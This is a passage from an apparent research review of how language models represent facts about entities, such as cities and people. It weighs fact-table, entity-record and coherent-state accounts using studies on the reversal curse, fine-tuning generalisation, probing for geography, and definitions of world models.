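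Both kinds of model store associations between keys and values, but the key is a long stretch of text in one case and the person's name in the other. Shuffling the facts favours the name as the key, because it is the only detail about the person that always comes before the employer. So whether a transformer builds an entity record depends partly on its training text. A model could have a record for a famous person but store a fact about an obscure one only as part of a sentence.

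Varied biographies of some people may also help a model recall facts about others. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Probes showed that these people's attributes had become more closely tied to their names. Adding general text instead of celebrity biographies didn't help. The model seems to have learned a common format for storing facts about people and used it even for those whose biographies didn't require it. This would be hard to explain if every fact had its own independent entry.

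The city where a person worked was an exception. It depended entirely on the employer, and the models tended to attach it to the company's name instead of the person's. They did worst on questions about it. A model can therefore have a good record of someone and still need a second lookup, such as from Meta to Menlo Park, for a fact that follows from that record.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) offers a different explanation for why varied wording helps. In its mathematical model, an MLP stores each fact together with the phrases that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the question format as a substitute only for the phrases that appeared with the fine-tuned facts. With 100 phrases and 20 fine-tuned facts, fine-tuning can cover at most 20 phrases if each fact came with one,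 but could cover all 100 if each came with five.

Better answers to questions don't prove that the attributes have moved into the person's vector, since fine-tuning may only make more of the stored phrases retrievable. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes are stronger evidence for an entity record because they detected the attributes at the name itself. Xu and Chen's model also has only one relation, so it can't be used to distinguish a fact table from an entity record.

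Researchers can also keep the same entities and teach the model to answer a new kind of prompt about them. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, used prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model must infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. A two-layer transformer that had learned facts about 256 artificial subjects scored almost zero on such prompts. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it could also answer for the other half. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model a new way to access facts it already had. We would expect this if the model stores all the subjects' attributes in a shared format, because a mechanism trained to read the attributes of some subjects would then work on the rest.

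### The reversal curse

The other result from 2023 was a failure to recall facts in the reverse of the order used in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description had come first in training, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of new prompts that gave the description. When the name had come first, it supplied the right description for 50.0% of new prompts that gave the name. When prompts reversed the training order, accuracy was never above 0.1%. After name-first training, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

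GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

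Key-value memory explains the curse easily. Suppose that the single-matrix memory W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ stores Cruise as a key k and his mother as the value v, so that Wk ≈ v. Going back from v to k would require the transpose of the matrix:

Wᵀv = Σ (vᵢ · v) kᵢ ≈ k

W contains all the information needed, but the network multiplies its input by W, never by Wᵀ. If the input is v, the result is Σ (kᵢ · v) vᵢ, which is only noise unless v also resembles one of the keys.

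An entity record has the same limitation, because Pfeiffer's record is separate from Cruise's, just as Ottawa's is from Canada's. Similarly, a phone book contains the information needed to find a number's owner, but the search is hard because the book is organised by name. The invented director's name and description refer to the same person, but storing the description as an attribute in her record doesn't teach the model to use it as a second key to that record.

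The reversal curse is also compatible with a coherent entity state, if that means only that the attributes of one entity depend on each other. It counts against a stronger claim, that the model stores a single link between Cruise and Pfeiffer that can be followed from either end. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B. That training step does not reward the model for being able to predict A from B later. Models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how they learn the fact rather than from an inability to make the inference.

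Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text, compared with 0% for Llama. Modified fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

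These methods make the model predict in both directions, so it could be storing two one-way associations instead of one link that works both ways. Training a model to use the text on both sides of a blank isn't a general solution either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model this way, and it still failed to attach many attributes to people's names. Given "Bellevue, WA", for instance, such a model can predict the city from the state without connecting either to the person born there.

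### A city known only by its distances

Models can sometimes infer an entity's identity from facts that never state it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities labelled with codes such as "City 50337". The codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city it was paired with, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

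When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also answer questions about the city's country. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. None of the training examples mentioned names, countries or food. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the trained models probably didn't work out the answer from remembered distances each time they were asked.

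A fact table with independent entries can't explain this result, because the model was never trained on the food of City 50337. But the model need not have derived a cuisine from coordinates, since GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. Fine-tuning may have moved the vector for "City 50337" close to the one for "Paris", so that every existing reader would return the same attributes for both. It may also have taught the model to retrieve "Paris" for the label and look up the rest from there. Both explanations use an existing record, and neither requires that record's attributes to depend on one another.

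The same study includes a partial exception to the reversal curse. Models that learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs could also work backwards from an output to its input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to invert such functions during their original training. Two invented names, by contrast, are not linked by a rule that the models could have learned earlier.

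### New facts for old readers

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) offer a more general explanation of such inferences in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They propose that pretraining leaves a model with components that already retrieve stored information and derive answers from it. Fine-tuning can then succeed by storing a new fact where those components will retrieve it.

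*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the example that if John lives in Tokyo, the people where he lives speak Japanese. A model that learns John's city from a new sentence has already learned which country Tokyo is in and what language people speak there. If the new fact reaches the component that other questions about John's home depend on, the model does not need to be trained on the language separately.

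This account combines parts of both views. The new fact may be stored as a key-value pair in an MLP, but its usefulness depends on whether many later computations can access it. The account also suggests why two training methods could teach the same sentence equally well and still differ in what the model can do with the fact. One method may store it where the model's existing computations can use it, while the other may store it where it affects only the trained sentence.

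A model doesn't need a coherent entity state to get the John example right, since a chain of lookups, like the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin, would give the same answer.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

In real models, it is hard to know which representation a new fact should enter. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this difficulty by using a small world whose structure he knew completely. It consists of the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. The model sees each city only as a random number, which gives no clue to its location.

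Seven geometric tasks provide the training data. They ask for:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the perimeter of a shape whose corners are cities
- whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others
- whether two lines between cities cross.

A typical training example is "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The model never sees a coordinate, but the coordinates determine every answer.

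Park first trained six-layer transformers on one task each. They arranged the cities in quite different ways. The distance task produced thread-like structures, angles produced a smooth surface, and compass directions produced separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most of these models. (The line-crossing task was the exception, as the model couldn't learn it alone.)

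To compare two models, Park centred each model's city vectors, computed the dot products between all pairs, and measured how similar the two lists of dot products were. The score is 1 if the arrangements of cities match apart from rotation and overall size. Some pairs of single-task models scored as low as 0.48. Any two models that were each trained on two tasks scored above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, plotting the city vectors along their main directions of variation produced a recognisable world map.

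Park then placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of a single task involving them. He mixed in older examples to keep the model from forgetting. If all seven tasks use the same map, a model that learns where Atlantis is from one task should be able to use its cities in the others.

That largely happened with training on angles, which improved the model's answers about Atlantis across all the tasks, but training on distances improved only its answers about distances. The information in the training data can't explain the difference, because the distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line determine a point on a flat map.

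Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks. He expected a model trained on a pair to do at least as well on every test as a model trained on only the better of the two tasks for that test. Models trained on pairs that included the distance task consistently did worse than he expected, so adding correct information about the new cities made the model less able to use them in other tasks.

The problem may have been that the new cities' vectors worked for the distance task but lay outside the region where a probe could read their locations. Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the vectors of 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis. When the model had been trained on angles and compass directions, the probe placed the new cities fairly close to their true positions. When the model had been trained on distances and perimeters, the probe failed completely. Across all pairs of tasks,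 errors were nearly ten times as large when one of the tasks was distance.

When Park included the Atlantis cities from the beginning of training, the model put them on the map as accurately as any others, so their odd location didn't cause the problem with distances. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem, which suggests that lack of capacity didn't cause it either.

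Training changes whatever reduces the error on the current examples, so it does not necessarily update a representation that many components share. Suppose that the component computing distances reads both the map and some other directions in a city's vector. Fine-tuning can then correct the distances by changing only the other directions, which leaves components that depend on the map without the new information. Park's experiment makes it more credible that failed ripple effects can come from an edit that bypasses a shared state, because a shared map exists in this case and ordinary training still fails to update it.

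The experiment doesn't establish this mechanism, though. Park calls the findings correlational. Tasks tended to transfer best to one another when their single-task models had arranged the cities similarly, but he didn't change that similarity to see whether transfer would improve. He also didn't use patching to test which directions the distance computation uses. That computation might have relied on its own representation from the start, in which case the map was less widely shared than it seemed. Distance was the only task that clearly differed from the others, and the models are tiny, with 128-entry vectors, so it's unclear how common the problem is in language models.

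GPT-3.5 learned to use City 50337 in new ways from distances and directions. The hidden cities in that experiment already had records in the model, and one adjustment could connect a new label to all of them. Atlantis had no such record, so the model had to put new cities in the right place on the map. Park's test is therefore harder, and a better test of whether a model can extend its representation of the world rather than find something already in it.

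### If Paris is a crab, is Munich?

The most extensive test on real language models is Mehri and Schütze's. They gave familiar places, rather than invented ones, a new attribute that depended on an old one. When the old attribute was a place's continent, for example, they assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned a model on statements about an imaginary novel in which Paris has a crab as its emblem, Tokyo a zebra, and so on, without mentioning the continents or the rule. They then tested whether the model would choose the crab for Munich, which wasn't in the training examples.

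They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so any differences concerned only the held-out subjects. For each relation, the researchers measured three things:

- **Recall:** how often the original model chose the right answer for the old relation, such as Europe for Paris, from the relation's possible answers.
- **Linear readability:** how well a linear probe could predict that answer from the original model's vector at the subject's last token, for subjects not used to train the probe.
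- **Generalisation:** how often the fine-tuned model chose the right new label for held-out subjects.

The table shows how strongly these measures were correlated across the 70 relations. A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly.

| Correlation with generalisation | Range across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
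| Linear readability, controlling for recall and three other factors | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The three other factors were the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects' names appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. The choice of animals made no difference. In one model, the researchers repeated the experiment with 13 other kinds of label, such as artefacts, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

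Recall thus predicts what a model can learn next less well than linear readability does. Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it helps the model generalise beyond recalling that fact, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. A model might recall equally reliably that Paris is in Europe and where a company has its headquarters, yet be able to use only one of these facts to learn a new relation.

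Entity records would explain this simply. If the vectors at "Paris" and "Munich" both contain "Europe" in the same form, fine-tuning only has to create a reader that maps "Europe" to "crab", and that reader will also work for Munich. If the vectors only identify the cities and a later table supplies their continents, fine-tuning can fit the examples by storing a separate animal for each training city, which would leave Munich without one. It could also learn to retrieve the continent first and then the animal, but the results suggest that this doesn't happen reliably enough to compensate when the continent is hard to read from the city's vector.

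### What the wrong answers show

Correlations across relations could still come from some other factor that makes a relation both easier to probe and easier to extend. The model's errors provide a test within each relation. For example, if the fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, and zebra stands for Asia, the researchers can trace the mistake by checking whether Asia is among the probe's three highest-ranked continents for Munich and whether it is among the original model's own top three.

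The researchers collected 37,571 such errors and, when several explanations fitted an error, split the credit equally among them. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, closer to the 7.3% expected after shuffling. The fine-tuned models' errors therefore tended to match what a linear probe could read from the subject's vector more than what the original model would have said. But most errors matched neither list, so this can be only part of the explanation.

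Some correlation between the scores of the probe and the fine-tuned model is also unsurprising, because both learn from labelled subjects to classify others, and both will do well if subjects with the same answer have similar vectors. The correlation is still informative, because the fine-tuned model could learn a different solution in its many layers, yet its success closely follows the simple probe's.

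A low probe score doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the vector, especially since the probe was trained on vectors reduced to their 16 main directions of variation. Showing that linear readability *causes* generalisation would require making the same facts more readable without changing how well the model recalls them, then repeating the fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li came close by varying the wording of biographies, but they used small models and changed the training data from the beginning.

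### Different accounts for different relations

Mehri and Schütze included only relations with at least five possible answers and at least five subjects for each answer. This excludes relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer, such as a company's CEO. If each CEO had a different animal, learning the animals of some companies would not help the model predict the animals of others.

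These results support the idea that the right account may vary by relation, which the failure of linear methods on CEOs and birth years had already suggested. An entity record describes attributes well when many entities share them and training text expresses them in many ways. A model may recall a more isolated fact just as reliably through an association that only one kind of question activates, which is closer to an entry in a fact table.

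Even an active fact doesn't show that a model has a coherent entity state. Fine-tuning can teach the model to map "Europe" to "crab" without making a city's other attributes depend on its continent. If researchers then changed the continent in Munich's vector to Asia, the model could answer "zebra" while still placing the city in Germany.

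## Whether many readers of one entity representation amount to a world model

Many components can read a city's continent, country and language from one vector even if none of those attributes depends on the others. Whether such a vector counts as a world model depends heavily on the definition, which varies widely. In 2025, Quanta Magazine compared a world model to a "computational snow globe", a miniature of reality in which an AI system can try out predictions and decisions before acting on them. Interpretability researchers often use the term for much less, such as a set of directions from which a probe can read a city's location.

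### A definition with four conditions

The definition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares a network's activations with a simplified description of the world. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network's input comes from a camera, and the description is the robot's position on a floor plan. Write w for the state of the room, z(w) for the activations that result when the camera films it, and φ(w) for the description. The activations contain a world model if some function g satisfies

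g(z(w)) = φ(w)

at least approximately. In other words, reading the robot's position from the activations gives the same result as marking it on the plan by looking at the room.

Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise g could compute the state of the room itself, and any network that preserved the camera's information would count as having a model of the room. In practice, g is usually a linear probe and φ is something a person could describe or label.

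Three further conditions rule out trivial cases, while a fourth, "local", makes the definition easier to satisfy:

- **Learned:** no equally simple function gives the same description directly from the network's input. If a linear map could turn the camera image into the robot's position, finding that position in the activations wouldn't show that the network had computed anything.
- **Emergent:** no equally simple function gives the description from the network's output. A network whose task is to rate the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment somewhere, so it isn't interesting to find it there.
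- **Causal:** the description helps determine some aspect of the output. In an earlier network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked how positive the review was. Fixing it at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made it write negative text.
- **Local:** the relationship may hold for only some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

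The definition does not depend on how well a network performs. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves so far, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They argue that debates about world models are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike the test. A table of move sequences cannot predict the next board for a sequence it doesn't list.

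### Applying the conditions to fan-out

Li and colleagues don't apply their conditions to facts about entities stored in a model's weights, so applying them here takes some interpretation. Let φ(Paris) be the list France, French, Europe, and let g be a linear probe on the vector at "Paris".

Fan-out can be causal, since swapping the continent in a city's vector usually changes the model's answer about that city's continent. It can also be limited to some kinds of facts. It holds better for cities' continents than for laureates' birth years, which researchers could not reliably read or swap.

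The "learned" criterion is harder to apply. A language model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that token. Any table of attributes can be written as a matrix with one column per token, and multiplying that matrix by the one-hot vector for "Paris" returns the column for Paris. Every such table is therefore a linear function of the input. On a strict reading, linear functions of the input don't count as learned, so no representation of a single-token name's attributes could qualify.

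Names of several tokens can pass this test. A linear function adds a separate contribution from each part of a name, so it can't score both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan highly without also scoring Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan highly. MLP layers can avoid this, as Pythia's do for the athletes. But it would be strange if a model could have a world model of Los Angeles and not of Paris just because "Los Angeles" has more tokens.

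A more useful version of the condition would fit the linear function on some entities and test it on others. The columns for Lyon and Nice contain no information about the column for Paris, so the one-hot input would fail this test. Vectors from inside the network do much better, since linear classifiers can usually identify an unseen city's country from them. Li and colleagues suggest a related control that compares the network's activations with a random function of the same input.

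Calling an attribute "emergent" is doubtful whenever that attribute is the answer to the prompt. If the model answers "France", anyone can read the country from the output. The output may also reveal other attributes, since a simple map from countries to languages would turn "France" into "French". Montreal is again a better test, because the answer to a prompt about its country is "Canada", which doesn't reveal that most people in Montreal speak French. If a probe still finds French in the vector at "Montreal", that attribute isn't a trivial consequence of the output.

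A fact table fails these tests. The vector at "Paris" contains no attributes for g to read, and the network represents the country later in the prompt only because it is about to output the country's name. An entity record can pass, at least with the modified version of "learned", and so can a coherent entity state. The definition does not rank the coherent state higher, because it has no criterion for whether the attributes depend on one another.

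### A map inside Llama 2

The best-known test concerns attributes that people seldom ask for in prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the vector at the last token of its name. For places the probes hadn't seen, the predictions from the largest model had an R² of 0.91, accounting for 91% of the variation in coordinates. For the death years of historical figures, R² was 0.84. More flexible, non-linear probes did little better.

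Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as we would expect from enrichment. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference. The vector therefore seems to contain a place's location whether or not the model needs it, which gives some support for calling the representation "emergent".

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. The model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then assign each country its average latitude and longitude, and the resulting map would come from the probe's training labels instead of the model.

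To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an average error of 50%. In the largest model, the average error rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out of training. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout, since features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

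They also found single neurons that track location or date and whose weights line up with the probes' directions. They take this as very strong evidence that the model uses the features, but the finding doesn't show that particular answers depend on them. Changing the representations and measuring the effect gives better evidence. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and report effects on next-word prediction and on a task that required geographic information.

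Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that Llama 2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". They say their maps and timelines are not a dynamic causal model, and they leave open whether Llama 2 uses them as part of one.

### The map that word counts already contain

Li and colleagues doubt that this map meets the "learned" condition. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the world, so a network might only be compressing its training text.

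Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much can be recovered from such counts. He repeated the probing with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it in a large collection of text. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have different vectors. The table gives results for places and people that have an article vector.

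| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Word vectors can do this because language varies from place to place. For instance, the vectors for names of places farther east are more similar to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for names of places farther west are more similar to those for American universities.

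Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. High scores therefore mostly show that a vector indicates the right country, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's worry. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, probes on every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This doesn't contradict the better results for missing countries, since a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, and Gurnee and Tegmark's measure penalizes a shifted or stretched map less.

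Llama 2 does seem to have some geography beyond country labels. Barenholtz removed everything in its vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, and a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static Wikipedia2Vec vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Some of the remaining order could come from subtler word associations, but the comparison favors the static vectors, because ambiguous place names are already resolved for them. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding can't establish that language models have world models, which leaves open whether they do.

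### Where the word counts get their map

One reply to the objection is that word counts contain a map because the world shaped the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out how this happens. They assume that how often two words occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name. In the simplest case, that of months, January and March should be as closely associated as June and August.

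Put these associations in a 12-by-12 table. Word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of such a table, and for evenly spaced points on a circle those eigenvectors are waves. The vector for month t therefore begins with entries proportional to

cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12)

and continues with faster waves. Plotting the first two entries puts the months in a circle. For places, slow waves across a map change gradually with position, so a linear probe can combine them to estimate coordinates. Faster waves add finer detail.

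The months' vectors still formed a circle in word embeddings of moderate size after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects how often months occur with many other words. Those words all carry information about the time of year, so the vectors keep their arrangement.

Attributes can become part of a vector in a similar way. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) assumes that each attribute of a word affects its co-occurrences independently. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum. The log co-occurrences for Paris would be the sum of a part for being French, a part for being a capital, and so on. This sum closely resembles the entity record that Ravfogel and colleagues'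 transformers learned from random facts. Word counts alone could therefore produce an entity record.

These results weaken the contrast between statistics and a model of the world, since recovering a hidden variable from text is a reasonable way to learn about it. The network's input also doesn't include the counts when it reads "Paris", so the weights have to summarise them from across the training text. The objection therefore shows that the map was easy to learn, not that the input already contained it. But it still removes a reason to think that the network does anything more elaborate than track associations.

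Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, offers a way to decide between the two descriptions. He argues that a match between activations and geography isn't enough for representation, because almost any structure matches many others. The model must also use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, some cells in rats' brains are active in particular places, and the connections between them reflect which places are adjacent. Several theories of route planning hold that the brain uses this match to find the shortest path. If a language model's vectors match both geography and word associations, we need to know which match explains the model's answers.

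In language models, the evidence for such a shared map is mixed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that moving an object's position in a three-dimensional subspace of the activations changes the direction a model names for it. The experiment covered relations such as "left of", not the stored locations of cities. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that patching spatial information shifts a model's answers. But the features involved were mostly specific to one kind of task, with little overlap between questions about relations, orientation and coordinates, which counts against the idea that many tasks read the same representation.

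### Maps, orreries and simulators

*Language Models as World Models*, a recorded lecture (Andreas, 2024), proposes ranking world models on a scale based on the questions they can answer, rather than using a yes-or-no definition. Its examples are models of the solar system. A map shows the planets' sizes and distances, so people can use it to answer many questions whose answers nobody wrote down, such as how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, also shows how the planets move, so it can be used to predict the next eclipse. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. That requires a full physical simulation, which takes far more work to set up and run.

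Andreas compares a language model's stored facts to a map and places language models as a whole somewhere between maps and orreries. On this scale, a fact table ranks below a map because it can only return answers stored in it. Entity records rank higher than a fact table because comparing them can produce answers that were never stored. With one record for each of 1,000 cities, a component that compares two records could determine whether the cities in each of the 499,500 possible pairs are in the same country. If the records contain coordinates, it could also estimate the distance between any two cities.

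Andreas also uses the scale to explain why edited facts don't spread. If researchers edit a model to make Sundar Pichai the CEO of Apple, its representation of Google doesn't change to match. Andreas likens this to tearing out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else, where nobody would expect the rest of the map to adjust. The failure of edits to spread is therefore evidence against the model being a simulator, but not against its being a map.

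"What if Paris were in Japan?" is also the kind of question a simulator is used to answer. A coherent entity state could be used to answer a few such questions about one city without representing change over time as an orrery does, so it doesn't fit neatly on a single scale.

A behavioural standard judges a system only by its answers. Li and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Vafa and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), among others, because Li and colleagues don't assume that perfect accuracy on a task requires a world model. This standard can't distinguish the three possibilities using ordinary questions about Paris. A table of correct facts gives consistent answers because the facts themselves are consistent. Differences appear only after something changes, and even then a chain of later lookups can make the answers look coherent.

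Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask about understanding instead of world models. They define three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "Golden Gate Bridge". A vector that only identifies an entity could be enough.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such concepts through particular facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It also includes keeping track of changes in the world.
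- **Principled understanding** replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them.

An entity record fits the middle level, at least for facts that don't change. A fact table might fit it too if its keys and values are concepts and not just strings of words. A coherent entity state could reach the highest level in a small way. If a model knows the countries of 1,000 cities, the currencies of 100 countries, and the rule that a city uses its country's currency, it doesn't need 1,000 separate entries for the cities' currencies. Beckmann and Queloz stress that higher and lower levels coexist in the same model, so a model might use this rule for some cities and memorise the currencies of others.

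| Standard | Fact table | Entity record | Coherent entity state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' definition | Fails | Can pass for some entities and attributes | Can pass on the same terms |
| Andreas's scale | A list of answers | A map | A map that can also answer some "what if" questions |
| Consistent answers to ordinary questions | Passes if its entries are correct | Passes if its entries are correct | Passes if its attributes are correct |
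| Consistent answers after one attribute changes | Fails unless later lookups supply the consequences | Fails unless later lookups supply the consequences | Passes |
| Beckmann and Queloz's levels | State of the world, on a loose reading | State of the world | Principled, where a rule replaces memorised facts |

### States that change within a text

Both the orrery and Beckmann and Queloz's middle level involve tracking change. A model gets little practice at this from facts like which country Paris is in, but plenty from stories and instructions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on short texts about seven boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Each text lists what each box contains, describes several changes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the" for the model to complete.

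If a model kept track of the contents of all the boxes as it read, its vector at the last token might contain the location of every object. Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama 13B to test this. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes identified the right box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to decide whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to work out one box's contents when the question names that box.

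The box's earlier and final contents became readable at around the same layers, which suggests that the model also doesn't process the changes one at a time. If it did, the earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces of text in parallel at the last token.

Attention heads find an object that the text adds to a box through its position in the text, much as they find the boxes' original contents. When the text removes an object, the model instead marks the object's name with a signal that later makes it a less likely answer, whichever box the question is about. Erasing this signal brought the object back as an answer. Probes also found a signal at the box's number, but erasing that one didn't bring the object back.

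This shortcut works in the standard test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues correctly predicted that it would fail in other situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out an object that was still in the box.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain one, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
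| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one, then asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it in another box and asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal signal in a single layer corrected most failures of the first two kinds. The larger model's near-perfect result in the third suggests that it somehow takes the order of events into account.

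These results qualify the classic evidence for entity states, which came from Li, Nye and Andreas's 2021 study of BART and T5. In his lecture, Andreas reports that their probes recovered the state of about 75% of the beakers in texts about mixing coloured liquids, but that assuming nothing had changed was right for 63%. He thinks the vectors in those experiments probably collect mostly what the text has recently stated about each object and what those statements imply.

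The box experiments are much weaker evidence against an entity state for Paris. A transformer can record a change to a box only at a later token, before the question has specified a box. By contrast, it can add the stored attributes of Paris as soon as it processes the name. A model could therefore have an entity record for stored facts and still gather changing facts only when a question requires them. The experiments do show that a model can give correct answers about a changing situation without maintaining the state we would naturally attribute to it, so evidence of fan-out for stored facts doesn't justify expecting the same model to track a situation coherently.

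### Whether the name fits

The best case for calling fan-out a world model is that it differs greatly from a fact table. The vector at "Paris" brings together facts that the training text stated separately. Probes can read some of these facts for cities that were not in the probes' training data, and editing one in the vector changes the model's answer predictably. The shared format also lets components combine two records to answer a question whose answer the model never stored. Road maps and atlases do little more than this, and we readily call them models of the world. On this view, reserving the term for simulators would exclude most of the models people use.

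The strongest objection is that a hotel register would also count as a world model. Reception, housekeeping and the restaurant can all use one guest's entry, but when the guest changes rooms, someone has to work out what follows and update every field. An entity record can likewise place Paris in Japan, in Europe and in the eurozone at once, and nothing in the record marks this as a contradiction. Ordinary word counts can produce such a record. And if the vector is only an identifier, the readers don't share facts, since each uses it to look up its own.

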